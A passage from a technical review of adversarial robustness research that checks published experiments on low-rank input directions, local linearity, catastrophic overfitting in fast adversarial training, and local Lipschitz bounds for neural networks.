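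With ordinary ReLUs, though, W₁ᵀr₁ combines only the rows of W₁ for inactive units, while the Jacobian depends only on the rows for active ones. In the three-layer example, W₁ᵀr₁ is (0, 4, 3) and the Jacobian is (1, 0, 0), so a small step along W₁ᵀr₁ has no effect on the output. In a trained network the two sets of rows are likely to overlap in direction, and a larger step may switch some units on. The strength of both effects depends on the trained weights, so experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether either effect can produce adversarial examples within a realistic budget.

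## Do the low-rank directions explain adversarial examples?

The low-rank expansion gives a few directions in input space at each input. If these directions explain adversarial examples, perturbations built from them should do nearly as much damage as the best attack, and perturbations perpendicular to them should do little. Rim and colleagues tested both predictions on their tsunami network, and Johnson and Rim ran related tests on their MNIST classifier.

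### The tsunami network

The network uses ground motion from the first minutes of an earthquake to forecast six hours of waves at three places near Puget Sound, Washington. Its input comes from 60 satellite-positioning stations, each recording eastward, northward and vertical movement at 512 time points, which gives 60 × 3 × 512 = 92,160 numbers. Its output is the water height at 256 time points for each place, or 768 numbers. The training data came from simulated earthquakes and had no measurement noise.

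Rim and colleagues analysed one network from an ensemble of 25 and did not test the ensemble's average. If a perturbation moved one network's forecast by 36% and did not affect the others, the average would move by only about 1.4%. But separately trained networks often share weaknesses, so the average could move by much more.

The network uses leaky ReLUs with a slope of 1/2, which makes it a favourable case for the expansion. An inactive unit still passes on half of any change in its input, so changing that input, as the input basis does, affects the forecast even if no unit switches on or off.

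### Splitting one attack into two parts

Rim and colleagues used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5% of the input to search for the perturbation that most increased the forecast's error. The perturbation they found changed the forecast by 36%, which gives an instability ratio of 72, far above their threshold of 20. PGD with an ℓ∞ projection produced less damaging perturbations but led to similar conclusions.

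They then split the perturbation into the part inside the low-rank subspace, which has at most 16 dimensions, and the part perpendicular to it. They rescaled each part to 0.5% of the input before adding it. They also took steps of the same size along each of the first six singular vectors of F_σ.

| Perturbation, all at 0.5% of the input | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Found by PGD | 36% |
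| Part inside the subspace, rescaled | 34% |
| Third singular vector of F_σ | 29% |
| Part outside the subspace, rescaled | 8% or 3% |

For the last row, the paper's main text gives an output change of 3% for an input change of 2%, but it also gives the size of the perturbation as 0.5%. The figure caption gives an output change of 8%. A poster by Rim and colleagues includes the same plot with printed labels of 0.08 for the output and 0.005 for the input, so 8% is probably correct. This is 16 times the size of the input perturbation and not far below the threshold for instability, although the caption describes the two sizes as close.

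Rescaling the two parts makes them easy to compare, but it hides how much of the original perturbation was in each. The published numbers nevertheless allow a rough estimate. Let c be the length of the inside part as a fraction of the whole, and s that of the outside part, so that c² + s² = 1. If the network responded linearly, the whole perturbation could change the forecast by at most

34c + 8s

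per cent. The largest possible value of this expression is √(34² + 8²) ≈ 34.9, slightly less than the observed 36. Rounding could just account for the gap, and so could a little nonlinearity. (With 3% in place of 8%, the limit is 34.1, and rounding alone is not enough.) Even if nonlinearity contributed two of the 36 points, c would have to be about 0.9 or more. The subspace would then contain at least 80% of the perturbation's squared length, compared with an average of less than 0.02% for a random direction. Rim and colleagues do not report this share, but they do remark that the projected perturbation looks similar to the original.

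This is good evidence that the subspace contained most of one damaging perturbation. However, all the figures in the table are for a single input, and the paper gives no averages over earthquakes.

The result for single directions is harder to interpret. Rim and colleagues single out the third singular vector of F_σ, but the first should stand out if the singular values ranked the directions by the damage they do. F₀ also acts on each direction and may add to the effect of F_σ or cancel part of it. In a plot of the coefficients, the basis vectors estimated from a small sample of terms seemed to come in much the same order as the singular vectors, so they might be a substitute that takes less computation.

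### Noise in the measurements

Rim and colleagues also added three kinds of random noise, with 1,000 samples of each, because real instruments do not produce perturbations designed to do damage. White noise is independent from one moment to the next. Brownian noise is the running total of small random steps, so it drifts slowly. The third kind, which they call power-law noise, has a Gaussian-shaped spectrum concentrated at low frequencies, so it is also smooth. The noise was about 5% of the input, ten times the limit set for the PGD attack.

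White noise had no significant effect on the forecast. Brownian and power-law noise caused much larger changes, with output-to-input ratios of up to 5 or 6. The printed formula for these ratios divides absolute sizes, so they may not be directly comparable with the instability ratio. In one Brownian example, 5% noise changed the forecast by 24%. Removing the part of the noise inside the low-rank subspace reduced the change to 3%. The same filter tended to reduce the ratios substantially across the larger samples.

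Rim and colleagues call the Brownian sample an adversarial example, but it does not meet their definition. It is ten times too large, and its instability ratio is 4.8, below the required minimum of 20. A 24% error in a tsunami forecast could still matter a lot, and a warning system is more likely to encounter drifting sensors than a PGD attack.

The filtering result is more impressive than it first appears, because the filter removes so little of the noise. The input consists of 60 × 3 = 180 separate time series. In a Brownian series that starts at zero, about 81% of the average squared length lies along a single slow curve. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all 180 series, a fixed subspace of 16 dimensions can contain on average at most

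16 × 0.81 / 180 ≈ 7%

of the squared length. The filter therefore leaves at least 93% of typical Brownian noise in place. Reducing the forecast change from 24% to 3% by removing so little suggests that the subspace contains most of the directions through which slow noise reaches the output. The displayed sample may have been unusually well aligned with the subspace, so the average reduction would be more informative than this one case.

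### Removing the subspace from MNIST attacks

The MNIST tests cover far more inputs. Johnson and Rim started with the adversarial examples that AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, found within a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.1. These fooled the classifier on 28.01% of the test set. For each one, they calculated the seven input basis vectors at the original image, removed the part of the perturbation in their span, and checked whether the classifier still gave the wrong label.

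The success rate fell to 9.20%, so about two thirds of the attacks stopped working. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace instead reduced it only to 25.42% (median of five trials, range 25.34% to 25.45%).

(The printed formula clips the projected perturbation itself to the range from 0 to 1. This would delete every change that darkens a pixel, and would probably have ruined many more attacks in the random trials. Johnson and Rim presumably clipped the perturbed image instead.)

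Unlike the tsunami study, this test did not rescale the perturbation after the projection. Removing part of a perturbation makes it shorter, and shorter perturbations fool the classifier less often, whatever their direction. AutoAttack's success rate falls from 28.01% at a budget of 0.1 to 11.08% at 0.075 and about 4% at 0.05. Interpolating between the last two figures gives a success rate of 9.20% at a budget of about 0.068. A shortened perturbation is unlikely to fool the classifier more often than a new attack of the same size, so shortening every perturbation by about a third would have been enough to produce the reported drop.

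If the subspace contained slightly more than half of a perturbation's squared length, removing that part would shorten the perturbation by a third. Johnson and Rim do not report the share. If it is that large, the lost length alone could explain the result, although finding half of a perturbation in 7 of 784 dimensions would itself be notable. If it is much smaller, the removed part must have been unusually important for its size. Either case would support some connection between the basis and adversarial examples.

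The random trials do not help to separate them. A random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average 7/784, or 0.9%, of the perturbation's squared length, so removing it shortens the perturbation by less than half a per cent. This still stopped about 9% of the successful attacks, which means many of them must have only just crossed the decision boundary.

### Attacking along the basis directions

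Johnson and Rim also used the basis vectors as attacks. From each test image, they stepped in both directions along each of the seven vectors and checked whether the predicted label became wrong. The steps ranged from 0.5 to 3 times the relative ℓ2 budget of 0.1. They did not clip the images, so some pixel values went slightly outside the valid range.

| Step length, relative to the image | Accuracy lost to basis directions (points) | Accuracy lost to AutoAttack (points) |
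|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 4.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 28.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | 81.94 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | not reported |
| 0.25 | 1.58 | not reported |
| 0.30 | 3.03 | not reported |

(The first AutoAttack figure is the difference between the published accuracies of 99.48% and 95.47%. The paper prints it as 4.20.)

They report a total success rate of 7.79%, compared with a median of 1.88% of images for the same test with random vectors. They conclude that the basis vectors span a space of "significantly adversarial" perturbations, but acknowledge that the attack is weaker than AutoAttack.

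The 7.79% total is exactly the sum of the six rows, so whether it is correct depends on what each row counts. If each row counts all the images fooled at that step length, the sum counts many images more than once, since an image that fails at one length will usually fail at greater lengths too. The true total would then be closer to 3%. If each row counts only the images that no shorter step had fooled, 7.79% is correct, but the success rate within the budget is 0.44 + 0.64 = 1.08%, not 0.64%. The table's description fits the first reading, but the arithmetic fits the second.

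On either reading, moving an image along a single basis direction finds few of the classifier's adversarial examples. Within the budget, this fools the classifier on at most about 1% of images, compared with 28.01% for AutoAttack. A fooling rate of 7.79% is also low for steps of up to 0.3, since AutoAttack fools the classifier on 81.94% of images with perturbations half that long.

This does not contradict the projection test, because a combination of several directions can be much more effective than any one of them. If the gap between two class scores shrinks at the same rate along each of seven perpendicular directions, it shrinks √7 ≈ 2.6 times as fast along their sum. The advantage can be larger if the vectors overlap, as basis vectors may. Johnson and Rim tested the seven vectors only one at a time, but a search over combinations of them would show how much damage perturbations within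 the subspace can do.

### Why random directions are a weak comparison

A random vector or subspace in pixel space resembles white noise, which barely affects most trained networks. Many other patterns would probably do more damage, so random directions are a weak baseline. The Householder directions outperform them, but this does not show that the expansion is the reason.

Alternatively, the Householder basis might work largely because of the weights, with little contribution from the activation pattern. The last step in calculating the input basis multiplies each ReLU correction by the transposed weight matrices, which favours directions that the weights amplify, whatever the correction was. For example, the matrix J = [3, 4; 0, 5] from the earlier examples amplifies a random direction by 5 on average (root mean square) and its worst direction by 6.71. Multiplying (1, 0) and (0, 1) by Jᵀ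 gives (3, 4) and (0, 5). J amplifies both of these by 6.40, or 95% of the maximum, although neither starting vector came from a ReLU correction.

Neither paper compares the Householder directions with the Jacobian's top singular vectors, which would be a more demanding test. Inside a linear region, no Householder direction can change the output more than the first singular vector does. Khrulkov and Oseledets had already fooled image classifiers with singular vectors of hidden layers, and Roth and colleagues had found that adversarial perturbations align with the Jacobian's top singular vectors.

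Those results suggest a simpler explanation for the tsunami experiment. If PGD found something close to the Jacobian's leading singular vectors, the Householder subspace probably contained a good approximation to them. That approximation would be useful because it requires no iteration, but it would not confirm Rim and colleagues' conjecture that the instability comes from F_σ. A perturbation inside the subspace also passes through F₀, and they did not report how much of the 34% change F₀ would produce by itself.

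The Jacobian is an especially strong alternative for a ten-class classifier, because removing at most ten directions from a perturbation removes every first-order change to the logits. Removing its top seven singular vectors instead of the seven Householder vectors might well lower the success rate below 9.20%.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would build several subspaces of the same dimension at each input and compare them on the same attacks:

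- The span of the Householder input basis at that input.
- The span of the Jacobian's top right singular vectors at that input.
- The span of vectors made by the Householder calculation with random vectors in place of the ReLU corrections. This would show whether the corrections matter or the weights do most of the work.
- The Householder subspace of a different input. If the directions really depend on the input, a borrowed subspace should do clearly worse.
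- The span of smooth patterns chosen without looking at the network, such as slow drifts shared by many stations or the main patterns of variation in the training images.

The first step would be to measure the share of each adversarial perturbation's squared length that lies in each subspace. The next would be to run the parts inside and outside each subspace through the network twice, once at their original lengths and once rescaled to the full budget. Reporting both results would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

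The experiment should also search for new attacks, with PGD confined first to the subspace and then to the directions perpendicular to it, because removing part of an existing attack may disable that attack while leaving others available. In the 2 × 2 example, the direction (0, 1) achieves 95% of the worst case, and the remaining direction, (1, 0), still achieves 3/6.71, or 45%. For small budgets, power iteration can measure both fractions. If P is the projection onto the subspace, they are the largest singular values of JP and J(I − P), divided by that of J.

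The comparison needs several perturbation budgets because the result may depend on the perturbation's size. Within one linear region, the Householder directions can at best match the Jacobian's singular vectors, so the comparison there measures how close they come and how much computing time they save. With larger budgets, the Householder directions could do better, because moving along them tends to switch on units that don't contribute to the Jacobian.

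A test of the conjecture about F_σ would also compare the change in the network's output, f(x + δ) − f(x), with F₀δ for each damaging perturbation. If the two were similar, the fixed linear part would account for the damage. If F₀δ were small, the damage would have to come from the ReLUs, though not necessarily through the directions in F_σ.

The tsunami model's 192 test earthquakes and 25 networks would allow 4,800 comparisons instead of one. The MNIST classifier has 10,000 test images, but a network trained on colour photographs would be a better second case, since Johnson and Rim do not claim that their results extend to higher-resolution data. If the Householder subspace matched the Jacobian's and clearly beat the one built from random corrections, the activation pattern would explain the sensitivity, as the two papers claim. If random corrections did equally well, the directions might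 still help find sensitive inputs with little computation, but the explanation would be the weights.

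## How far the linear approximation can be trusted

Power iteration finds the worst perturbation for the linear map at an input, which may not be the worst one for the network. Before relying on this perturbation at a given budget, one should measure how well the linear map predicts the network's output at that budget. An upper bound on the output change can then give the maximum damage that both the linear map and a gradient search could have missed.

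### Measuring the error

The check for one input goes as follows:

1. Compute σ₁ and v₁ by power iteration.
2. Choose a grid of budgets, for example from a hundredth of the largest perturbation of interest up to twice that perturbation.
3. At each budget ε, take steps of length ε along v₁, −v₁ and about 20 random directions. Include the perturbation that PGD finds at that budget.
4. For each step δ, run the network at x + δ to get the actual change, and compute the linear prediction, Jδ.
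5. Record the relative error,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ‖ / (σ₁ε).

The denominator is the largest change that the linear map predicts within the perturbation budget, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of that change. Dividing by ‖Jδ‖ would also work for most random directions, but not for directions that J maps to zero.

For the toy network at (3, 3.1), v₁ is (1, 1)/√2 and σ₁ is 1.41, but the direction (1, −1)/√2 is more damaging. Step 3 includes PGD because it can find such directions.

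| Budget | Along v₁: predicted, actual | Along (1, −1)/√2: predicted, actual | Relative error along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0, 1.24 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.28, 0.28 | 0, 5.49 | 19.4 |

A check along v₁ alone would find no error at any of these budgets.

*Semantic Router* (2025) applies a similar check to models that take both images and text. The image features were nearly linear for small steps, and the linear approximation's error grew with step size. But the paper's error measure divides by the size of the whole output, which can make a poor prediction look good. If an output of size 100 changes by 2 and the linear map predicts a change of 1, the measured error is about 1%, although the prediction missed half the change.

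*SORA* (2026) describes a quicker check, by Rocamora and colleagues, that needs no Jacobian. It compares the loss L at two random points a and b in the ℓ∞ box around the input with the loss at a point c = (1 − t)a + tb between them. If L is linear, then L(c) = (1 − t)L(a) + tL(b), so the squared difference between the two sides measures the departure from linearity.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports this measure for 10,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 0.00355 for an ordinary network and 0.0000082 for an adversarially trained one. The measure does not divide by the size of the change in loss, so some of this difference may arise because the adversarially trained network's loss changes less overall. For the ordinary network, the standard deviation was more than seven times the average, so a few images were probably much less linear than the rest.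 The median and the worst case are therefore worth reporting alongside the average. Results at random points are also weak evidence about the directions that an attack would choose.

### How curvature limits the range

In a network with smooth activation functions, the error at small budgets comes mostly from curvature. Suppose that one output has slope s along a direction v, and that the slope changes at a rate κ, the curvature. A step of length ε then changes the output by about

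sε + ½κε².

The quadratic term is κε/(2s) times the linear term. With a slope s of 2 and a curvature κ of 40, this ratio is 10ε, so the quadratic term is half the linear one at ε = 0.05. The linear prediction there is 0.1, and the actual change is 0.15. A step of the same length in the opposite direction changes the output by −0.05 instead of the predicted −0.1. To keep the error below a tenth of the linear prediction, ε must be below 0.01.

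Three runs of the network are enough to estimate the curvature along v:

κ ≈ [f(x + hv) − 2f(x) + f(x − hv)] / h².

Curvature can also change which direction is worst. Suppose one direction has a slope of 2 and a curvature of 40, and a second has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100. At ε = 0.01, the first changes the output by 0.022 and the second by 0.015. At ε = 0.05, the first changes it by 0.15 and the second by 0.175, so the second is now worse. The singular vectors don't show this reversal because they depend only on slopes.

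### Why a ReLU network bends

Inside a linear region, a ReLU network has no curvature. Its slope jumps at the boundaries between regions, and many small jumps in the same direction have much the same effect as curvature.

For example, a function could have a slope of 2 at t = 0 that rises by 0.4 at each of t = 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. By t = 0.05, the function has crossed five boundaries and risen by 0.15, as much as the smooth function with a curvature of 40. But if h is 0.001, the formula above gives a curvature of zero, because all three points lie in the same region. For ReLU networks, h should therefore be about as large as the budget.

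*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that the maximum number of regions is typically polynomial in the network's width and exponential in the input dimension and the number of layers. What matters for a perturbation is how close the nearest boundaries are. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate this distance exactly. If a unit receives z and the gradient of z with respect to the input is ∇z, the unit's boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of

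|z| / ‖∇z‖,

and the smallest such distance over all units is the distance to the edge of the region. For other norms, the denominator is the dual norm of ∇z. In the toy network at (4, 3), the two units receive 7 and 1 and both gradients have length √2, so the boundaries are 4.95 and 0.707 away. The linear map is exact for every perturbation shorter than 0.707.

In trained networks, the distance to the nearest boundary is tiny. Lee and colleagues found a median of 0.0006 for an ordinary four-layer MNIST classifier, and no two of the 10,000 test images were in the same region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 1% of a typical image's norm has a length of about 0.092, which is 150 times the median distance and 10 times the largest for any test image. Almost any perturbation budget of practical interest therefore crosses many boundaries.

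### Training for larger linear regions

Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. Maximising the smallest distance directly is difficult, so they added a simpler penalty for each unit:

‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|).

The first term makes each unit less sensitive to the input, and the second keeps its pre-activation at least 1 away from zero. Fixing the activation pattern makes the network affine. The gradients were then found by forward passes with one input entry switched on at a time, which avoids a backward pass for every unit. For speed, the method can use a random sample of entries. With three entries per step, training took 2.3 times as long as usual.

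| MNIST classifier | Accuracy | Median distance to a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| Moderate penalty | 98% | 0.0092 |
| Strong penalty | 97% | 0.0297 |

The median rose about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. Even the largest median is less than a third of the 1% perturbation. The strong penalty also had the undesirable effect of sometimes putting similar-looking digits with different labels, such as 1s and 7s, in the same region.

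The gains were much smaller on a residual network for photographs in 256 categories. The network has about 270,000 inputs, so calculating the exact distances would have taken too much computation. Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient changed within an ℓ∞ box around each image. The penalty reduced the median change by about 6%, both for random points in the box and for the worst points they found.

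A network can be linear over a wide region and still be unstable. The toy network at (4, 3) is exactly linear within a radius of 0.707, yet it amplifies perturbations in one direction 42-fold. Enlarging the region keeps the Jacobian exact farther from the point but does not shrink its singular values. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* addresses both region size and stability by pushing region boundaries and decision boundaries away from the training points. When the nearest decision boundary is close enough relative to the edge of the region, one can calculate the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly. This worked for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset.

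### Near-linearity at the scale of attacks

The linear map can remain useful even after a perturbation crosses many activation boundaries, because switching one unit out of thousands may change the Jacobian very little, and the effects of several switches may partly cancel.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) distinguishes three scales of distance from an input, following earlier work by Bubeck and colleagues. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU switches and the network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale, the network is highly nonlinear. The mesoscopic scale, between these two, is the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Bubeck and colleagues proved that networks with random weights are almost linear at this scale.

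Melamed and colleagues used this idea to improve AutoAttack, which directs its targeted attacks at the nine classes with the highest scores after the predicted one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the easiest one to reach may not be among those nine. Their attack, MALT, selects targets as follows:

1. Take the 100 classes with the highest scores, apart from the predicted class.
2. For each one, divide the gap between the predicted class's logit and its own by the length of the gradient of that gap.
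3. Run targeted Auto-PGD on the nine classes with the smallest results.

The ratio in step 2 is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but MALT calculates it only once, at the original image. The printed formula subtracts the logits in the opposite order, which makes every ratio negative, so taking the minimum would select the most distant class. For the ℓ∞ budgets in the experiments, the linear estimate would strictly use the gradient's ℓ1 norm instead of its ℓ2 norm.

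On nine networks designed to resist attacks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and usually on a few more. On one ImageNet network, for example, it reduced adversarial accuracy to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack. Two of the extra successes targeted classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by score. Scoring all 1,000 classes instead of 100 gave the same accuracy.

MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727. MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Most of the saving comes from leaving out Square Attack and FAB, two AutoAttack components that account for 7,727 passes.

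MALT's success is only indirect evidence of linearity. The largest improvement was 0.07 percentage points, or about seven images out of 10,000. MALT can also succeed when its linear estimates are quite inaccurate, as long as they rank the classes in roughly the right order.

Melamed and colleagues also tested linearity directly, by dividing a step within the attack budget into 100 parts and measuring how much the gradient had changed after each part. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. In the gradient direction, each part changed it only slightly, but the changes accumulated. The average total change was nearly the same for both datasets, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many input values.

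In plots for individual images, the logits stayed close to the linear prediction as the input moved toward an adversarial example, except for images that were hard to attack. The linear map may therefore be least reliable for images where adversarial examples are also hardest to find. The networks tested were robust, and Roth and colleagues had found that the linear prediction fails much sooner in ordinary networks.

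### What the MALT theorem proves

The theorem behind MALT covers a two-layer network with a single output, trained on d-dimensional data that lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part perpendicular to the subspace never changes. It keeps its random initial value, and random networks are nearly linear.

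Take a data point and a perturbation of length R perpendicular to the subspace. With probability above 1 − 2q, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes by at most

20SR · (√(log(h/q)/(d − k)) + log(1/q)/h),

and its original length is at least

β √(1 − 2√(log(1/q)/d)).

Here h is the number of hidden units, β is the smallest slope of the activation function, and S is an upper bound on how fast that slope changes. If β and S stay fixed while d − k and h grow together, the relative change in the gradient tends to zero for any R that grows more slowly than √(d − k).

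The bound is weak for inputs of ordinary size. With d = 3,072 as in CIFAR-100, k = 72, h = 3,000, q = 0.01, S = 1, β = 0.5 and R = 1, the gradient's length is at least 0.48, but the theorem allows it to change by up to 1.33. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function with a positive slope everywhere, which excludes ReLU. It plausibly explains near-linearity, but the experiments are better evidence of it in deep networks.

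### Sudden loss of linearity during training

A network's linear range can collapse during adversarial training. FGSM, the one-step attack, assumes that the loss is linear within the budget. Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses nearly all its resistance to PGD within a single epoch (one pass through the training data).

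Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ℓ∞ box around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and about 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23.

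| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one gradient step was nearly as effective as several. Afterwards, following the gradient at the image no longer led to adversarial examples, and the network looked twice as robust to the attack used in its training.

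Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the cause in a single-layer convolutional network with four filters, which failed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel-level noise. On a clean image its outputs were mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify individual filters responsible for the failure in deeper networks.

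Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this works by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps it where the linear approximation is accurate. With the recommended settings, the random start reduces a budget of 8/255 to an effective size of about 7/255. When they used plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and stopped training before any collapse, adversarial accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. But according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), even a later and more effective way of adding noise fails to prevent the collapse at larger budgets.

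More recent work has looked for warning signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before it, the attack produces a few examples that lower the loss instead of raising it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) finds that the concentration of the gradient in a few input entries changes sharply as the collapse begins.

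In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) measured the collapse batch by batch. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. Checks made once per epoch missed this decline. Three-step PGD was also misleading, since accuracy under it rose to 86% while the network failed against ten-step PGD. Anyone training with a one-step attack should therefore measure this cosine about every 50 batches and judge robustness with a longer attack.

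### Language models

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small perturbation can change an embedding continuously, but replacing one token with another makes it jump, possibly far beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) derives the effect of changing one token's embedding, to first order. If J is the Jacobian of the model's final internal vector with respect to that embedding, an ℓ2 change of size ε moves the final vector along a direction v by at most ε‖vᵀJ‖, to first order. The derivation does not establish how small ε must be for this estimate to hold.

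*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) examines the Jacobians of individual layers with respect to their input activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, a few singular values dominated each Jacobian, and different samples had very similar spectra. The linear approximation was accurate enough to steer the activations towards chosen targets. This is evidence that individual layers are nearly linear locally, but small errors may accumulate when a perturbed embedding passes through the whole model.

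*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* computes a detached Jacobian, which holds some input-dependent factors fixed. Multiplying it by the input embeddings reproduces the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output this way, but that is not evidence against local linearity. The toy network is exactly affine around (4, 3), yet multiplying its Jacobian by the input gives (7, 30) instead of the output, (7, 0), because the product leaves out the bias. Testing the linear range would require perturbing the embeddings and comparing changes in the output, as in the five-step check.

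### Bounding the output change from above

If L is at least as large as the local Lipschitz constant within radius ε of an input, no perturbation of size at most ε can change the output by more than Lε. This bound holds for every such perturbation, including any that a search might miss, but it may be far larger than the true maximum change.

The product of the layers' largest singular values is the easiest bound to compute. It assumes that the direction each layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies by diag(10, 0.1) and the next by diag(0.1, 10), where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Both largest singular values are 10, so the bound is 100, but the product of the matrices is diag(1, 1), which amplifies nothing. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes two tighter methods. SeqLip accounts for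 how well the singular vectors of successive layers line up, and LipSDP expresses the properties of the activation functions as constraints in an optimisation problem.

Further improvement comes from considering only inputs near x. *RecurJac* (2018) bounds every entry of the Jacobian over a neighbourhood:

1. Bound the input to each ReLU over the neighbourhood. The ReLU's slope is 1 if the unit must be on, 0 if it must be off, and somewhere between 0 and 1 if it could be either.
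2. Write each Jacobian entry for the last two layers as a sum over hidden units, where each term is a weight times a slope times a weight.
3. For the upper bound, give positive terms their largest possible slope and negative terms their smallest. Do the reverse for the lower bound.
4. Work back through the earlier layers in the same way.

Within a radius of 0.2 of (3, 3.1) in the toy network, the first ReLU is always on and the second can be on or off. The derivative of y₂ is then between 0 and 30 with respect to x₁, and between −30 and 0 with respect to x₂. Taking the largest absolute value of each entry of the Jacobian gives [1, 1; 30, 30], whose largest singular value is 42.5. No perturbation of length 0.2 can therefore change the output by more than 8.5. PGD found a change of 5.5, so the largest possible change is between 5.5 and 8.5.

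Interval bounds become loose when many units are undecided, because each entry can take its extreme value independently of the others. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) generalises RecurJac and replaces some of its intervals with tighter linear bounds.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, use a simpler calculation that also works on large networks. For each unit, they compute the largest value z̄ that its pre-activation z can reach within the budget. The ReLU then amplifies changes by at most

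r = (max(0, z̄) − max(0, z)) / (z̄ − z).

Each unit in a layer has a factor r, which is 1 if the unit is on, 0 if it cannot switch on, and between 0 and 1 if it is off but could switch on. Each row of the layer's weights is multiplied by its unit's r, the columns for inputs that are always zero are removed, and the largest singular value of the result is found by power iteration. Multiplying the layer's perturbation budget by this singular value gives the budget for the next layer, and the product of the singular values over all layers bounds the network's local Lipschitz constant.

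For the toy network at (3, 4), the second ReLU cannot switch on within a radius of 0.2. Removing its column from the output layer lowers the bound from 42.4 to 1.41, which is exact. The printed algorithm does not remove columns from a final layer without ReLUs, but doing so is valid. At (3, 3.1), the second ReLU could switch on, so the bound stays at 42.4. Max-pooling leaves the bound unchanged if the windows do not overlap. If they do, it multiplies the bound by the square root of the largest number of windows that share an entry, because changing one entry can then affect several outputs.

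### From a bound to a safe radius

For a classifier, closing a logit margin of m takes an output change of at least m/√2. If L is a valid bound for radius ε, no perturbation of that size can change the label as long as

Lε < m/√2.

L usually grows with ε because more units can switch, so Avant and Morgansen increase ε until the condition fails. The last ε that satisfies the condition is a guaranteed safe radius. For regression, one can replace m/√2 with the largest acceptable output change.

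The toy network's outputs, treated as logits, are 7 and −30 at (3, 4), so the margin is 37. Up to a radius of 0.707, the second ReLU stays off, L is 1.41, and the condition holds easily. Beyond that radius, L jumps to 42.4 and the condition fails. The condition therefore gives a safe radius of 0.707, although the nearest input with a different label is 1.58 away.

Avant and Morgansen calculated safe radii for one image per network. Their local bound gave radii of 0.052 for a seven-layer MNIST classifier and 0.0042 for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. These are about 100 and 11 times, respectively, the radii from the product of the layer norms, but they are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, about 400 times the safe radius.

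Computing the bound for one image and one budget on a single graphics card took 0.1 seconds for the MNIST network, 1 second for the CIFAR-10 network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16. LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the MNIST network, and SeqLip had not finished with VGG-16 after 48 hours.

Exact methods encode every possible switch within the neighbourhood as an optimisation problem, which limits them to small networks. CLEVER instead samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to estimate the largest one. Its estimates can be closer to the true constant, but they are not guaranteed bounds, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) aims to make optimisation-based bounds practical for deeper networks by replacing LipSDP's single large problem with calculations on parts of the network. It uses the range of inputs near x to tighten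 the result, which is still a strict upper bound.

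## Predicting which inputs will give unstable outputs

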